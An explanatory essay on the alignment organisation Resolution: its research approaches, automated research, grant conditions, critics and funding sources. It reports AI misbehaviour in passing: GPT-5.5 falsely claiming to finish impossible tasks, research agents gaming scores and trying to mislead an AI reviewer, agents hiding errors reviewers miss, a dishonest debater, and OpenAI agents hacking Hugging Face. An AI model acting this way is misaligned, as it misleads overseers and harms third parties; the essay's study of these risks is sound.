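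One such reason could come from a better understanding of training. Imagine every possible version of a neural network as a point in a landscape, where height is the size of its errors. Training moves the network downhill. Many versions behave identically, so the lowest ground contains flat regions that cross each other or come to sharp points. Researchers in singular learning theory, Timaeus's speciality, use the shape of the ground at these places to predict what a network will learn. Resolution hopes to find out when in training people can best influence a model's behaviour, though they would still have to decide what behaviour to reward.

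Scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check directly, could help with that. Irving is known for a version called debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. If the answer depends on 1,000 steps, the judge cannot check them all, but the opposing AI can point to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that one. This fails if a dishonest debater makes an argument so tangled that neither AI can find the error. Irving thinks most later experiments on scalable oversight were too weak to detect this problem.

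The founders also want asymptotic guarantees, which are theorems that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably small given enough training and data. Suppose somebody proved that after *n* training examples the chance is at most 1/√*n*. A million examples would guarantee a chance of at most one in a thousand, but guaranteeing one in a million would take a trillion examples. Resolution plans to prove such theorems under simplifying assumptions, not for neural networks themselves, and then try to bring real training closer to those assumptions. LawZero must also close the gap between its mathematics and real models.

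The founders know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed, so they are pursuing several and admit that all of them could fail. Five independent approaches with a 10% chance each would have a 41% chance of producing at least one success. But these approaches are not independent, because they all rely on AI to speed up the research. Suppose that this has an even chance of working in time, and that each approach has a 20% chance if it does and no chance if it doesn't. Each approach still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 34%. (All these probabilities are invented.)

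Resolution expects work on each approach to help the others. For example, debate might have a safe outcome in theory that training never reaches in practice, and learning theorists might be able to find out whether training would reach it. The founders worry that separate organisations would exchange ideas too rarely. If superintelligence arrived in three years, exchanging ideas every six months would allow six exchanges. Resolution is therefore putting the teams in one organisation, although each research director will have substantial autonomy to choose a direction and hire staff.

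### Why theory should make automation easier

By 2026 AI agents could run experiments and do serious mathematics, and Resolution wants to use them to do much of its research. Agents that can test thousands of ideas will produce many results that only look like progress. The founders think theory can help filter these out, because an idea then has to make mathematical sense as well as pass experiments. A computer can also check a fully written-out proof with little computation.

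The cost of checking results matters more as research gets cheaper. If agents produce 100 results for $10,000, and an expert paid $150 an hour needs five hours to check each one, checking costs $75,000. Halving the price of the agents would save only $5,000, while checking half the results automatically would save $37,500.

In October 2026 Resolution published an example of this kind of work, a proof of Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 478*). The theorem shows that mathematicians can replace a shape that has crossings or sharp points with a smooth version that is easier to analyse. It is important in singular learning theory, and Resolution's name refers partly to it. A researcher worked with agents on a 112-page plan, and the agents then wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They took about a week, used an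 estimated $135,000 worth of AI processing and produced about 600,000 lines.

Mathematicians had known for decades that the theorem was true, so the project discovered nothing new about AI. But it gave Resolution a reliable foundation, which the team has already used to extend parts of singular learning theory. This is good evidence that a small group can now buy exact mathematics in large quantities. Choosing mathematics that will help align a model is harder, as Aaronson found at OpenAI.

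### What the extra $52 million depends on

Resolution describes the grant as a base of $108 million plus $52 million that depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". The base includes a small budget for regranting to other alignment researchers and to shared services for the field. The rest can pay for computing, though not large training runs, and for salaries well above those at charities and universities. The founders had hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, so the base alone falls within that range.

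Both published conditions concern the inputs to the research rather than its results. Hiring gives some evidence of quality, because experienced researchers have usually examined the plans closely before they join. But if "success" means the number of people hired, Resolution could meet the condition by lowering its standards. Computing needs are even easier to increase. At October's price, $52 million would pay for about 385 projects like the formalisation of Hironaka's theorem, and an organisation with thousands of agents can always find more work for them.

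There are good reasons not to tie the money to results. A team that has to prove a theorem by a deadline will choose an easy one. Resolution also considers finding obstacles to alignment part of its purpose, so it should not lose funding for a useful negative result. Coefficient Giving could have avoided both problems by tying part of the $52 million to an outside review. The reviewers could recommend continued funding for a team that had shown convincingly why its own approach would not work.

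Coefficient Giving can withhold the conditional money or decline to renew the grant. Resolution has no other funder yet, so it could close if the grant is not renewed. The founders plan to seek more money from several sources once they can show success with partly automated research, and are preparing to ask for at least ten times their original target. Funders considering a request that large would need to judge the research itself, but Resolution has not published a standard outsiders could use to decide whether it has succeeded.

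### Why Coefficient Giving moved so quickly

Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after its first conversation with the founders. In 2016, under its old name, it recruited eight outside reviewers and spent many staff hours on MIRI's papers before giving MIRI $500,000, about 1/300 of the Resolution grant.

In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of those programmes gives two reasons for hurrying. AI that transforms the world may arrive within a few years, sooner than many experts had expected. A large amount of new philanthropic money may also be coming, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use it well. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

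Coefficient Giving has also simplified its procedures. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Staff time is still the main limit on its giving, which favours large grants. At the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant of about $42,000, giving away $160 million would have taken some 3,800 decisions.

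Speed matters if superintelligence is close. If it is three years away, a three-month review uses up a twelfth of the remaining time. Irving's long public record also gave Coefficient Giving more evidence to judge him by than it would have had for a stranger. But Coefficient Giving could have been both fast and careful, for example by paying $20 million in the sixth week and reviewing the research plans while Resolution hired its first staff. The best argument for promising more at once is that experienced people may not leave secure jobs for an organisation with only a year's funding. That supports a large commitment, but it does not explain why nobody outside the two organisations can see how Coefficient Giving assessed the research.

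### The founders' own doubts

A month before Resolution launched, Irving and Pfau warned in a paper with Bowkis and other colleagues that automated alignment research could fail unnoticed even if no AI agent tried to sabotage it.

Shared mistakes are one way this could happen. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, all ten could fail together, so the risk is around one in twenty. (These probabilities are also invented.) Agents that share the same training are especially likely to make the same mistakes, and they can produce too many papers for reviewers to trace each one's assumptions.

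Training can also make the remaining errors harder to find. If developers reward agents for research that human reviewers approve of, the agents will learn to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice but may keep making the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. As evidence that such problems already exist, they cite OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible programming tasks 29% of the time.

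The founders plan to study such failures while trying to make automation work, and say they are not confident that it will work in time. In an online comment, Irving noted that many organisations intend to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, and that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". Writing about these risks should make Resolution less likely to overlook them, and it gives Coefficient Giving questions to ask before it provides more funding.

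Automation already works well on problems with a clear score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents looked for ways to train faults such as flattery and deception out of small models. On all seven faults for which human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computers that trained the models, and the researchers were paid $150. The comparison favoured the agents because only they could revise their methods, and because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

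The experiment also found that agents that began from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. This seems to count against Resolution's plan to build its research around the taste of experienced people. The plan could still be right, because taste may add little when a benchmark ranks every attempt but a great deal when nobody knows what to measure. AI companies can easily pay for work that a benchmark can rank, so a charity gets more for its money by funding work on problems that nobody yet knows how to measure.

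Even the measurable work had to be monitored for cheating, and monitors caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight others, an agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of these attempts produced a method that the study reported as a success. But the researchers had a score and a list of rules to check against, and Resolution often won't have either.

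### What critics think of the plan

Yudkowsky and Irving debated Resolution's plans at a conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky thinks aligning a superintelligence is beyond today's institutions or anything much like them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI are right that alignment research will come too late, the most useful thing Resolution could produce is a clear demonstration of why alignment is hard, which might help persuade governments to stop.

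The founders think safety teams inside AI companies have settled on too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental. One reason they did not join a company is that they "might need to yell", as they put it, if they find only obstacles. However, failing to solve a problem is weak evidence that nobody can solve it. To persuade sceptics, Resolution would need an obstacle that other researchers can examine, such as a proof that a popular method fails under realistic conditions. It intends to publish quickly and openly unless a result could be misused, so other researchers should be able to check its work, which they could not do with MIRI's secret projects.

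Paul Christiano's view is closer to Resolution's. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will find the answer while they are rapidly improving one another. This supports trying several approaches and learning to use AI for research. But he gave a one-in-three chance that, if nothing slows development, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. In that case, Resolution would still be hiring when its research needed to be finished.

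### Many small teams or one large one

AISI's Alignment Project spreads its money far more widely. Irving's team ran it before several members left to start Resolution. Alex Holness-Tofts led the project's strategy and operations, according to a profile by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The project began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. It had £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 awards, according to UK AISI. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is more than four times that amount.

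| | Resolution | The Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | One organisation, with 40 to 80 staff planned | 60 awards in the first round |
| Size of award | $160 million | Usually £50,000 to £1 million |
| Selection | Six weeks of talks with one funder | Open call and expert review |
| Source of money | Coefficient Giving alone | Governments, charities and companies |

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains why the company gave $7.5 million, about a fifth of the fund. OpenAI wants outsiders to pursue different ideas, in fields such as game theory, cognitive science and cryptography, in case today's methods stop working. It has no say in who gets the money. Its contribution pays for additional projects that reviewers had already approved.

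Separate teams are less likely to make the same mistake, which matters a great deal if Bowkis and colleagues are right about shared errors. A failed £200,000 project also costs little. But a university group with such a grant cannot spend $135,000 on a week of computing, and it may not hear about a useful idea elsewhere until someone publishes it. Resolution should be better at developing ideas that depend on each other, while small grants are better for finding ideas that nobody at Resolution would have had. Resolution's own regranting budget could pay for some of those, though its staff would then be choosing among people who might prove them wrong.

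### More money than founders

Coefficient Giving now has more projects it would like to see than people to start them. Its *Project Tailwind* invites founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives, and it thinks many staff at AI companies could do more good by leaving to start something. Grantmakers also push existing grantees to be more ambitious, according to *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*. Coefficient Giving recently awarded more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which measures AI progress.

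A large grant does not create experienced researchers. Resolution's founders were already working on alignment, and AISI lost its chief scientist to the new organisation. Suppose Resolution eventually employs 60 people, 45 of whom would otherwise have done similar work elsewhere. The grant would then have added 15 people to the field and, if the founders are right, made the other 45 more productive. The founders acknowledge that they may worsen the shortage by hiring people who could have founded other organisations. They do not plan to take on beginners who need a lot of mentoring, so others will have to train them.

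Founders can also come from other fields. Cryptographers helped start the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), which aims to define safety properties precisely and design systems that have them from the start. Cryptographers have long turned vague ideas such as secrecy into exact definitions, the skill Aaronson found lacking in alignment. Resolution has a similar aim to RESI's, and a funder who supported both would have two groups able to check each other's assumptions.

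### When AI fortunes pay for AI safety

Resolution expects a "third wave" of American philanthropy, funded by the OpenAI Foundation and people who own shares in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving if OpenAI and Anthropic complete their planned stock market listings (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Only part of that would go to AI safety.

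In Fortune (2026), critics of the technology industry's approach to giving argued that donors do not need to build new institutions, since America's 1.8 million nonprofits already use about $600 billion a year. That is a good argument for donors who want to reduce poverty, but hardly any of those nonprofits could employ a specialist in singular learning theory.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, identified a more serious problem: independent scrutiny of AI companies may come to depend on what those companies are worth. Suppose donors plan to give a safety institute $1 billion worth of AI shares over ten years. If the institute persuades governments to halt AI development and the shares lose 80% of their value, it loses $800 million of future income, and its staff would know this without anyone threatening them.

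In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. Redwood's main funder was Coefficient Giving, whose money still comes mostly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. A report on OpenAI would be harder to trust if the investigators were counting on OpenAI's share price to rise.

Coefficient Giving is trying to rely less on one family. Cari Tuna, Moskovitz's wife and partner in his philanthropy, told Stanford PACS that the organization directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025. This helps only if the new donors did not all make their money in the same industry. Donors with AI shares could also sell them and give the cash upfront, so that a later fall in the share price would not affect the gift. A company can also pay into a fund whose reviewers it does not choose,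 as OpenAI did with the Alignment Project.

None of this would make Resolution fully independent of the AI companies, because it needs their models for its research. Part of its computing budget will go to companies whose products it may one day have to call unsafe. Resolution also expects companies to keep some of their best models from the public for long periods and to share them only with organisations that have strong security, if at all. A company that disliked Resolution's conclusions could slow its work by refusing access, however much money Resolution had.
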